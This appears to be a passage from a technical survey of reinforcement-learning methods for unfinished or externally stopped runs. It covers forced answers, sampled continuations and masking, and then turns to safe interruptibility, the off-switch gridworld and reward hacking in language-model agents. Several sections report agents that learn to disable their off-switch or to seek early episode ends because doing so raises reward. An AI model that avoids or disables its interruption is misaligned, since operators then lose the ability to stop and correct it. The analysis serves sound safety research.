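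JET raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 28.7% to 32.0% and cut its average answer from 11,046 tokens to 6,641. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 51.3% to 54.0%, and its average answer fell from 9,812 tokens to 7,981. Han and colleagues also trained the larger model using DAPO without forced answers or the bonus. It reached 53.3% with 8,414 tokens, so JET's advantage at that size is small.

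JET aims to teach the model to stop sooner, and a forced answer suits that purpose because it shows how well the model does if it answers now. The continuation value depends instead on how well the model would do if it kept reasoning. In the notation used for early guesses, forcing an answer measures $p$, while the missing return with no cap is $q$.

The value of a forced answer can differ greatly from the value of continuing. When Han and colleagues kept three-quarters of the reasoning on MATH-500, the model still solved more than 90% of the problems it had solved with its full reasoning, but earlier cuts lost many more. Suppose that each of the two cut-off answers in the earlier group of eight has a 30% chance of being right if the model answers at once and a 75% chance if it continues. Scoring them at 0.30 gives them an advantage of −0.63, while scoring them at their continuation value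 would give +0.15. The error can also go the other way, because some answers that had been wrong came out right when Han and colleagues cut the reasoning short.

A forced answer gives the correct return if the deployed system also forces one, as some systems could by inserting the same instruction whenever a response reaches the limit. The model's task then includes answering from whatever reasoning it has done so far, and $p$ is the quantity training should maximise.

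Forced answers also take little compute, since the model writes only a conclusion. But the trainer has to decide whether to include the added instruction in the loss, since the model did not generate it. JET includes it, so the model can learn to produce such a sentence by itself. A trainer who only wants a score for the reasoning would mask the instruction. Han and colleagues did not test forced answers as a replacement for missing scores. JET cuts only completed responses, and it needs their full length to find the 25% mark.

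### Sampling several endings

To estimate the continuation value itself, the model can write several endings from the point where the answer stopped. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, use this to replace PPO's critic. An older algorithm had estimated values in the same way for simulated control tasks, but it needed a simulator that could restart from the middle of an episode, and few can. With text this is easy, because feeding the partial answer back to the model restores the state exactly. The estimate from $K$ endings $\eta_1, \dots, \eta_K$ is their average return:

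$$\hat{V}(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\eta_k)$$

This average is correct in expectation for any $K$ if the current model generates the endings and each one finishes. VinePPO samples nine endings from the start of each reasoning step. A step's advantage is the estimated value at its end minus the estimated value at its start, and every token in the step gets that same advantage. VinePPO uses the endings only to estimate values, not as training data.

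Kazemnejad and colleagues compared VinePPO with PPO on maths problems, changing only how the method estimates values. VinePPO reached higher accuracy with both models they tried. Its training steps took up to twice as long as PPO's with a 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long with a 1.1-billion-parameter one. It still reached PPO's best accuracy about 1.5 times as fast with the larger model and three times as fast with the smaller.

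The researchers then checked both kinds of estimate against averages of 256 endings. VinePPO's estimates were within 0.05 of that average 70 to 90% of the time throughout training, while the critic's share started low and rose to 65%. Nine endings are too few to explain such precision on their own. If the true success rate is 0.75, only seven right out of nine gives an average within 0.05, and that happens 30% of the time. Most of the points they tested must have had a success rate close to 0 or 1, where even a few endings agree. The sampled estimates became more accurate towards the end of an answer, while the critic's became less accurate. This favours sampling, because a length cap cuts answers off late.

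*Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to much longer answers. The researchers argue that sampling at every step would take too much compute for modern reasoning models, so they sample at only one point. After the model finishes an answer, their method keeps the first 90% of the reasoning, samples eight endings from there, and replaces the answer's score with the endings' average score. GRPO then compares these averages within the group without a critic, using the same calculation that gave +0.15 in the group of eight.

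Qian and colleagues wanted to correct misleading scores on finished answers rather than fill in missing scores. A model can guess right after poor reasoning, or make a mistake at the end of a good solution. When they sampled new endings for short, correct answers to hard problems, only about 74% of the endings were right. A single score is therefore a rough guide to the quality of the reasoning, even when the answer is complete.

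Qian and colleagues trained NVIDIA's 30-billion-parameter Nemotron-3-Nano on DAPO's problems. It scored 95.4% on AIME 2026, compared with 91.5% after ordinary GRPO and 89.6% before training. GRPO with 128 full answers per problem, which used eight times as much compute per step as ordinary GRPO, reached only 91.9%. The gap over ordinary GRPO is little more than one problem out of 30, and they chose each method's best checkpoint by its scores on the AIME tests. The gain on AIME 2025 was similar, at 4.6 points, but on AIME 2024 it was only 0.4. With a Qwen model of the same size, the gains on the three tests ranged from 0 to 2.3 points.

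### Noise and cost

If the true success rate is $c$, the average of $K$ independent endings has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{c\,(1-c)}{K}}$$

With eight endings and a rate of 0.75, this is $\sqrt{0.1875/8} \approx 0.15$. The table lists the noise next to Qian and colleagues' results for different numbers of endings. They treat the first row as ordinary GRPO.

| Endings per answer | Standard error at 0.75 | Standard error at 0.95 | AIME 2026 accuracy (%) |
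|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 91.5 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 94.6 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 94.0 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 95.4 |
| 16 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 95.2 |

An error of 0.15 is too large to distinguish a continuation value of 0.75 from 0.67, where the advantage in the group of eight changes sign. Reducing the error to 0.05 would take 75 endings. But the fair comparison is with the first row, because an answer that runs to completion has only one ending, and GRPO routinely learns from scores that noisy. Eight endings give a cut-off answer a more reliable score than the finished answers in its group have.

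Eight endings are also enough to detect larger differences. For the earlier pair of cut-off answers, with continuation values of 0.95 and 0.55, the better answer gets the higher average about 96% of the time when each has eight endings. With one ending each, it does so 43% of the time, and most of the other cases are ties.

Recovering a missing return takes extra tokens. Suppose the cap is 16,000 tokens, the six finished answers average 8,000, and the two cut-off answers each need 5,000 more. The group has used 80,000 tokens. Letting both answers finish once adds 10,000, and sampling eight endings for each adds 80,000, which doubles the total. Double-Rollout also roughly doubles the generation work, because its eight endings, each covering a tenth of the reasoning, add 80% of the reasoning's length, plus the final responses. Sampling at every step takes far more tokens. For one answer of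 16,000 tokens with 100 reasoning steps, nine endings per step would take about 7 million. Filling in a missing return requires an estimate only at the point where the answer stopped.

Double-Rollout uses little compute partly because the length of the original answer is known, so each ending can be limited to a tenth of the original reasoning's length plus 1,000 tokens for maths or 4,000 for coding. With an interrupted answer, the trainer doesn't know how much remains and has to guess a limit, and any ending that reaches it has no score either. A high limit makes this rare but uses more compute.

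The position of the cut matters too. Keeping half or three-quarters of the reasoning worked nearly as well as keeping 90%, but keeping a quarter or less left the model worse than before training. If the method kept none of the reasoning, every answer in the group would have the same true value as the prompt. Any difference between the averages would be noise, and dividing by the group's standard deviation would magnify it. When an answer stops very early, sampled endings mostly measure how hard the problem is. Li, Li and colleagues' critic had the same weakness.

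### Shortening the update instead of the answer

Some methods cut answers without losing a return. Hwang and Kim (2026), in *PS-PPO*, want to reduce the time and memory that a critic-free update takes, so they train on only the beginning of each answer. The name suggests a remedy for unfinished answers, but the order of operations rules this out. Their algorithm first samples complete answers, then scores them and computes the group's advantages. Only after that does it draw a random cut-off $H$ for each answer, and the update uses the tokens up to $H$:

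$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \frac{1}{\xi_t}\,\hat{A}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\xi_t$ is the probability that the cut-off falls at or after token $t$. A token that is kept in the update a quarter of the time gets four times the weight when it is kept, so the average update is the same as with the full answer. The advantage $\hat{A}$ already includes the final score, so no continuation value is needed. If an outside stop had interrupted the answer, $\hat{A}$ would be missing for every token, including those before $H$.

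PS-PPO reduced update time by 33 to 45% and peak memory by 15 to 17% with answers of up to 1,024 tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with it scored 85.0% on MATH-500, compared with 85.2% for DAPO. PS-PPO does not save generation time, since the model still writes every answer to the end.

In preliminary measurements, Hwang and Kim sampled 32 endings from many points in a model's maths answers and found that the success rate often settled well before the end. If most late cut-offs come after that point, a few sampled endings should often be enough to estimate the value of an interrupted answer. However, these answers were short by current standards, and some long answers correct themselves near the end.

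### When the model can continue

Resuming, forcing an answer and sampling continuations all depend on restoring the state at the cut-off. For a maths answer, the text is the whole state, so the training code can restore it exactly, any number of times. A tool-using agent may also have changed files or sent messages, and feeding the text back does not undo those actions or recreate their effects in a new copy of the environment.

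These methods also require more tokens, which most length caps exist to save. Forcing an answer takes the fewest, resuming takes as many as the answer needs, and sampling endings takes at least eight times as many as resuming. A trainer could use fewer tokens by sampling endings for only a random subset of the cut-off answers and masking the rest. If the cap is part of the task, there is no missing return to recover.

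Finally, these methods require permission to continue running the model. A trainer who set a length cap to save computation can extend it by a few thousand tokens, but an operator who stops an agent may be forbidding any further generation. Even forcing an answer requires the model to run again. A critic can estimate the value of the existing text without further generation.

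## Agents stopped from outside: timeouts, step limits and off-switches

A language model agent issues commands, reads the results and decides what to do next. Its run can stop because a tool hangs, because it reaches its step limit, or because a person presses an off-switch. The chance of such a stop often depends on what the agent does. An agent that launches a slow test suite is more likely to time out than one that reads a file, and an operator is more likely to switch off an agent that deletes files. If a stop lowers the return, training favours actions that make stops less likely.

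Off-switches also need a different scoring rule from length caps, where a score of 0 is accurate if the same limit applies in use. That rule would give a stopped run 0, because the off-switch will exist in use too, but most operators don't want an agent that plans around its off-switch. They need a score that leaves out the reward lost by being stopped, even though the loss is real.

### Safe interruptibility

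In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong asked how to train an agent that learns neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them. Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, a person has to shut it down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. A trip outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average, less than sorting. The robot learns to stay indoors, although the owner cares more about the boxes outside.

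Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour instead of an event in its environment. While it lasts, the agent follows an interruption policy $\pi^{\text{INT}}$, such as standing still, in place of its own policy $\pi$. Its actual behaviour is a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{actual}}(a \mid s) = u\,I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + \big(1 - u\,I(s)\big)\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

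Here $I(s)$ shows whether state $s$ calls for an interruption, and $u$ is the chance that the interruption takes effect. During training, $u$ rises towards 1 but stays below it, because the agent must sometimes get past the point of interruption to learn what lies beyond. The agent is safely interruptible if its own policy still becomes optimal for the task without interruptions, which means it learns to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again.

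Q-learning passes this test, and a close relative called Sarsa fails it. Both keep a table $Q(s, a)$ of estimated returns, and after each step they move one entry towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{t+1})$$

Q-learning computes its target from the value of the best next action, even if the agent takes a different one. If the operator forces the robot to stand still in state $s'$, the target stays the same. Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes, including a forced one, so reward lost to interruptions lowers the estimated values of the states that lead to them.

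The proof that Sarsa fails uses a task with two options and a discount factor of 0.5. The first option gives a reward of 0.9 at every step and never leads to an interruption, for a discounted total of 1.8. The second gives a reward of 1 at every step, for a total of 2, but passes through a state where an interruption forces an action with a reward of 0. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, the second option's value falls below 1.75, and Sarsa learns to choose the first. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by drawing the next action in Sarsa's target from the agent's own policy, so that a forced action no longer enters the update.

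*Interruptibility* (Yudkowsky, 2017) summarises the remedy roughly as updating after an interruption as if the agent had received exactly its expected reward. This is bootstrapping, because the prediction for an uninterrupted run replaces the reward that the interruption prevented. GRPO has no such prediction, so an interruption that lowers the return also lowers the advantage of every action before it.

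Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods, the family that includes REINFORCE, can easily become safely interruptible. Their proof for Q-learning assumes that the agent can return to every state and try every action there repeatedly. A language model's state is the whole transcript so far, so it will rarely return to the same state. In a footnote, they warn that removing interrupted histories from the training data is likely to introduce a bias, which is a reason to be careful with masking.

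### The off-switch gridworld

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test of this problem. An agent has to cross a grid to a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. Its path runs through a narrow corridor with an interruption cell. When the agent enters that cell, there is a 50% chance that it gets stuck there until the episode ends at step 100, still losing a point each step. A button elsewhere on the grid disables the interruption, but the agent has to take a detour to reach it.

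The direct route takes 8 steps and the detour takes 12, according to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which uses the same task with language-model agents. An uninterrupted agent earns 42 points on the direct route and 38 on the detour to press the button. An interrupted agent ends with −100. The direct route averages (42 − 100)/2 = −29 points, so an agent that maximises reward presses the button. Even rare interruptions would lead it to do so, because the detour has the higher average reward once the chance of interruption exceeds 4/142, or about 3%.

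The test has a separate safety score, which the agent never sees and which counts only episodes without an interruption. The direct route scores higher on this measure, 42 to 38, so a safely interruptible agent should take it and accept the risk of being interrupted.

Leike and colleagues trained two agents with small networks for a million steps each. A2C, a policy-gradient method with a critic, learned to press the button. Rainbow, an elaborate version of Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicts. The curves average the best 15 of 20 runs for each agent.

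Rainbow's result depended on which action it recorded when it was interrupted. In the interruption cell, the agent chooses to go left towards the goal, but the interruption replaces this with a move up into a wall. Leike and colleagues had to change their code so that Rainbow recorded the move up. If it had recorded "left" and then stayed put, it would have learned that going left often fails, and the value of the corridor would have dropped.

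A2C bootstraps from its critic every five steps, but this did not remove the agent's incentive to press the button. The environment scored an interruption as part of the task, deducting a point per step. A critic trained on those returns learns to predict the lost points, just as it can learn to predict failure near a length cap, so even accurate predictions can teach the agent to press the button. To remove the incentive, the critic would have to predict the return of an uninterrupted run, and A2C would have to bootstrap from that value when the interruption begins.

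Leike and colleagues list policy gradient methods among those that are not safely interruptible, citing Orseau and Armstrong, who had proved this only for Sarsa. The A2C result supports this claim in one environment. Leike and colleagues also mention Riedl and Harrison's proposal to continue an interrupted episode in simulation. The proposal resembles sampling continuations from a half-written answer, and would need both a simulator and permission to keep the model running.

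### Two actions and four ways to score a stop

How the training code treats stopped runs can determine what GRPO learns. In a made-up example, an agent chooses between two actions at the start of a task. Action $a$ would succeed 80% of the time if every run could finish, but something outside the agent stops half of the runs that start with $a$, regardless of how they would have ended. Action $b$ succeeds 75% of the time, and nothing stops its runs. The group is large, the model samples both actions equally often, and the code doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation.

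If stopped runs score 0, action $a$ averages 0.40 and action $b$ averages 0.75. The group mean is 0.575, so training favours $b$. If each stopped run instead receives its true continuation value, the averages are 0.80 and 0.75, and training favours $a$. The table gives the average advantage per run for each treatment, counting a masked run as zero.

| Treatment of stopped runs | Action $a$ | Action $b$ | Training favours |
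|---|---|---|---|
| Scored 0 | −0.175 | +0.175 | $b$ |
| Scored at their continuation value | +0.025 | −0.025 | $a$ |
| Masked after taking the group mean | +0.11 | +0.175 | $b$ |
| Masked before taking the group mean | +0.017 | −0.017 | $a$ |

When the code masks the stopped runs after taking the mean, they still lower the baseline to 0.575. A finished run of action $a$ beats the baseline by 0.225 on average, but only half of the runs finish, so the average push toward $a$ is 0.11 per run. Action $b$ beats the baseline by only 0.175, but does so in every run. Both pushes are positive, but the two probabilities must add up to one, so $b$, with the larger push, becomes more likely and $a$ less likely.

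When the code masks before taking the mean, the baseline is the success rate among finished runs, 0.767. Suppose more generally that the model picks $a$ with probability $\pi_a$ and $b$ with probability $\pi_b$, that shares $f_a$ and $f_b$ of their runs finish, and that the finished ones succeed at rates $q_a$ and $q_b$. The gap between the two average advantages is then

$$\frac{f_a f_b\,(q_a - q_b)}{\pi_a f_a + \pi_b f_b}$$

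Its sign depends only on $q_a - q_b$, so stops can slow the learning but can't reverse it. In the example, the gap is 0.033, compared with 0.05 when every run finishes.

Rare stops do less harm, but how rare they have to be depends on how stopped runs are handled. If they are scored 0, training favours $b$ once more than 6.25% of the runs of action $a$ are stopped. If they are masked after the mean is computed, the threshold is about 32%.

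Masking before the mean gives the right answer only if, for a given action, whether a run is stopped is independent of how it would have ended. A power cut might meet this condition, but a length cap doesn't, because it stops the long runs, which tend to differ from the short ones. Suppose action $a$ succeeds 60% of the time, and in every 100 runs a cap stops all 40 failures and 10 of the successes. The 50 runs that finish all succeed, so masking before the mean compares 1.00 for $a$ with 0.75 for $b$ and favours $a$, although $b$ is better. Scoring the stopped runs 0 compares 0.50 with 0.75 and correctly favours $b$.

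An operator who stops runs that are going badly creates the same selection effect. Masking those runs removes the incentive to avoid the operator, but it also prevents training from penalising the bad behaviour in them. Orseau and Armstrong avoid this conflict by assuming that the reward function is correct, so that harmful actions reduce reward whether or not anyone intervenes. In practice, a trainer could mask the stop and penalise the harmful act separately, if someone can identify that act.

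### Timeouts and step limits in agent training

Most outside stops in current training are automatic. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes a coding agent with 32 billion parameters. The agent gets a real software project with a reported fault and can run commands, search, edit files and submit its work. Its reward is 1 if the changed code passes a selection of the project's tests within five minutes, and 0 otherwise. Training on about 4,500 such tasks took six days on 64 processors and raised the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real software faults, from 23% to 42%.

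The DeepSWE team extended DAPO's Overlong Filtering to agents and called the result compact filtering. It masks every run that fills the model's context, takes more than 20 minutes to generate or reaches the maximum number of steps. In a comparison with a 14-billion-parameter model, the mask prevented or delayed a collapse in reward. With the mask, the agent also wrote less at each step but took more steps.

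Together AI's mask is meant to withhold undeserved reward, whereas DAPO's was meant to spare sound reasoning an undeserved penalty. A coding agent may fix the bug in its first ten steps without noticing, then edit random files until it runs out of steps. If its code still passes the tests, training would also reinforce the random edits. With such runs masked, the agent earns reward only when it submits deliberately.

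A coding agent's return is not always missing after a stop, because the trainer can run the tests on the files the agent left. Like the score for a forced answer in maths, the result measures only the current state of the work. An agent stopped halfway through a sound repair may have left the project broken, and would then score 0.

DeepSWE uses the leave-one-out baseline from RLOO, but Together AI does not say whether masked runs still count in it. In the two-action example, that choice decides which action wins. DeepSWE's runs also stop for different reasons. Each training step started 512 containers (isolated copies of a project) in parallel, and the load from several experiments at once crashed the software that managed the containers. Such a crash has little to do with any one agent's actions, so masking the runs it stops is fairly safe. A step limit acts more like a length cap, because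 it stops agents that are stuck or have a hard task.

Long waits make timeouts hard to avoid altogether. Gholipour and colleagues note that waiting for tools and environments raises the cost of agent runs and makes it more uneven. A fixed timeout can therefore stop a run on a busy server even though the same run would have finished on a quiet one.

*Video-o3* (2026) trains a model to look for clues in long videos over several turns, and masks runs that exceed the limit on turns or on context. The code first computes each advantage from the mean and standard deviation of the whole group, then multiplies it by 1 if the run finished and 0 if it did not. The stated aim is to avoid penalising runs that exceed the turn limit. But if those runs score 0, they still lower the baseline, as in the third row of the table. Training then favours a way of searching that finishes over one that often exceeds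 the limit, even if the second finds the right answer more often when it has time.

*When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* (2026) gives a stricter condition for masking. It trains robot policies with GRPO, keeping the advantage throughout successful runs but masking it after a chosen point in failed ones. Masking leaves the expected update unchanged if the masked part would have contributed zero on average, given the information that remains. Every run in this work has a real final score, so the result does not directly cover missing returns. The condition fails in the two-action example because the stopped runs of action $a$ would have contributed +0.025 each. Masking before the mean therefore changes the size of the update but keeps its direction.

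### Whether language models learn to avoid being stopped

None of the most closely related published experiments shows a GRPO-trained language model learning to avoid outside stops because they reduce its reward, though such an experiment may exist elsewhere. For now, the claim that GRPO would produce this behaviour is based on how returns are calculated and on how A2C behaved in a small grid.

The closest work is Çağatan and Zhao (2026), *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. They rewrote the gridworlds as text and first tested four large models without training them on the tasks. The prompt showed the grid and the possible actions but did not explain the goal or the rewards. Episodes lasted at most 50 steps. These are the average results on the off-switch task.

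| Model | Reward | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −46.6 | −45.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | −33.4 | −17.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −8.9 | 30.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −1.6 | 41.3 |

An agent that always pressed the button and went on to the goal would get about 38 on both measures. One that always took the direct route would average (42 − 50)/2 = −4 in reward and 42 in safety, which is close to the last row. The model that looked safest was therefore walking into the interruption cell. Its transcripts show that it mistook the cell for an object to collect and, when interrupted, concluded that it had picked the object up. Çağatan and Zhao call the high safety score accidental. The test shows how the models behave when they don't understand the switch, but gives little evidence of what they would learn from being stopped.

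Çağatan and Zhao then used GRPO to train Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on four other gridworlds. In one of these, Island Navigation, GRPO changed how some models' episodes ended. The agent has to reach a goal while avoiding water, and stepping into the water ends the episode. The models with up to 7 billion parameters learned to head for the water. Çağatan and Zhao think these models mistook water for the goal, probably because both end the episode, and that GRPO reinforced the mistake because a short episode collects fewer penalties than a long, aimless one.

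Suppose one run in a group of four reaches the water after 3 steps and scores −3, while the others wander for 50 steps and score −50 each. The mean is −38.25, so the run that ended in the water gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58, although all four failed. One of the 14-billion-parameter training runs did learn to reach the goal, but this result did not hold across random seeds.

The Island Navigation results are evidence that GRPO can train a language model to seek an early end to an episode when that saves reward. In the off-switch task, an early stop loses reward, so the same comparison of returns should favour pressing the button. This is an inference, and it requires the model to press the button sometimes during training. If no run in a group does, GRPO compares only trips through the corridor that differ by luck. The other gridworlds suggest that the model might never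 try the button. In Boat Race, the models settled on the first rewarding habit they found, stepping back and forth on one tile, and never sampled a full lap, which scores far better on the safety measure.

Stops also have to occur during training to shape what a model learns. Stopping a model only after training has no effect on the returns that GRPO compares. Timeouts and step limits do occur in training, and a model that learns to avoid slow commands because of them may just have become more efficient. That wouldn't show that the model also avoids people who might switch it off, and neither the DeepSWE nor the Video-o3 experiments tested for this.

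The off-switch task would be a good test because its interruptions depend on a coin toss, which meets the condition that length caps violate. One could train the same model in three ways, with stopped runs given their full penalty, masked after the group mean is computed, or masked before it, and count how often each version presses the button. By the same arithmetic as for the two actions, the first two treatments should favour the button and the third the direct route.
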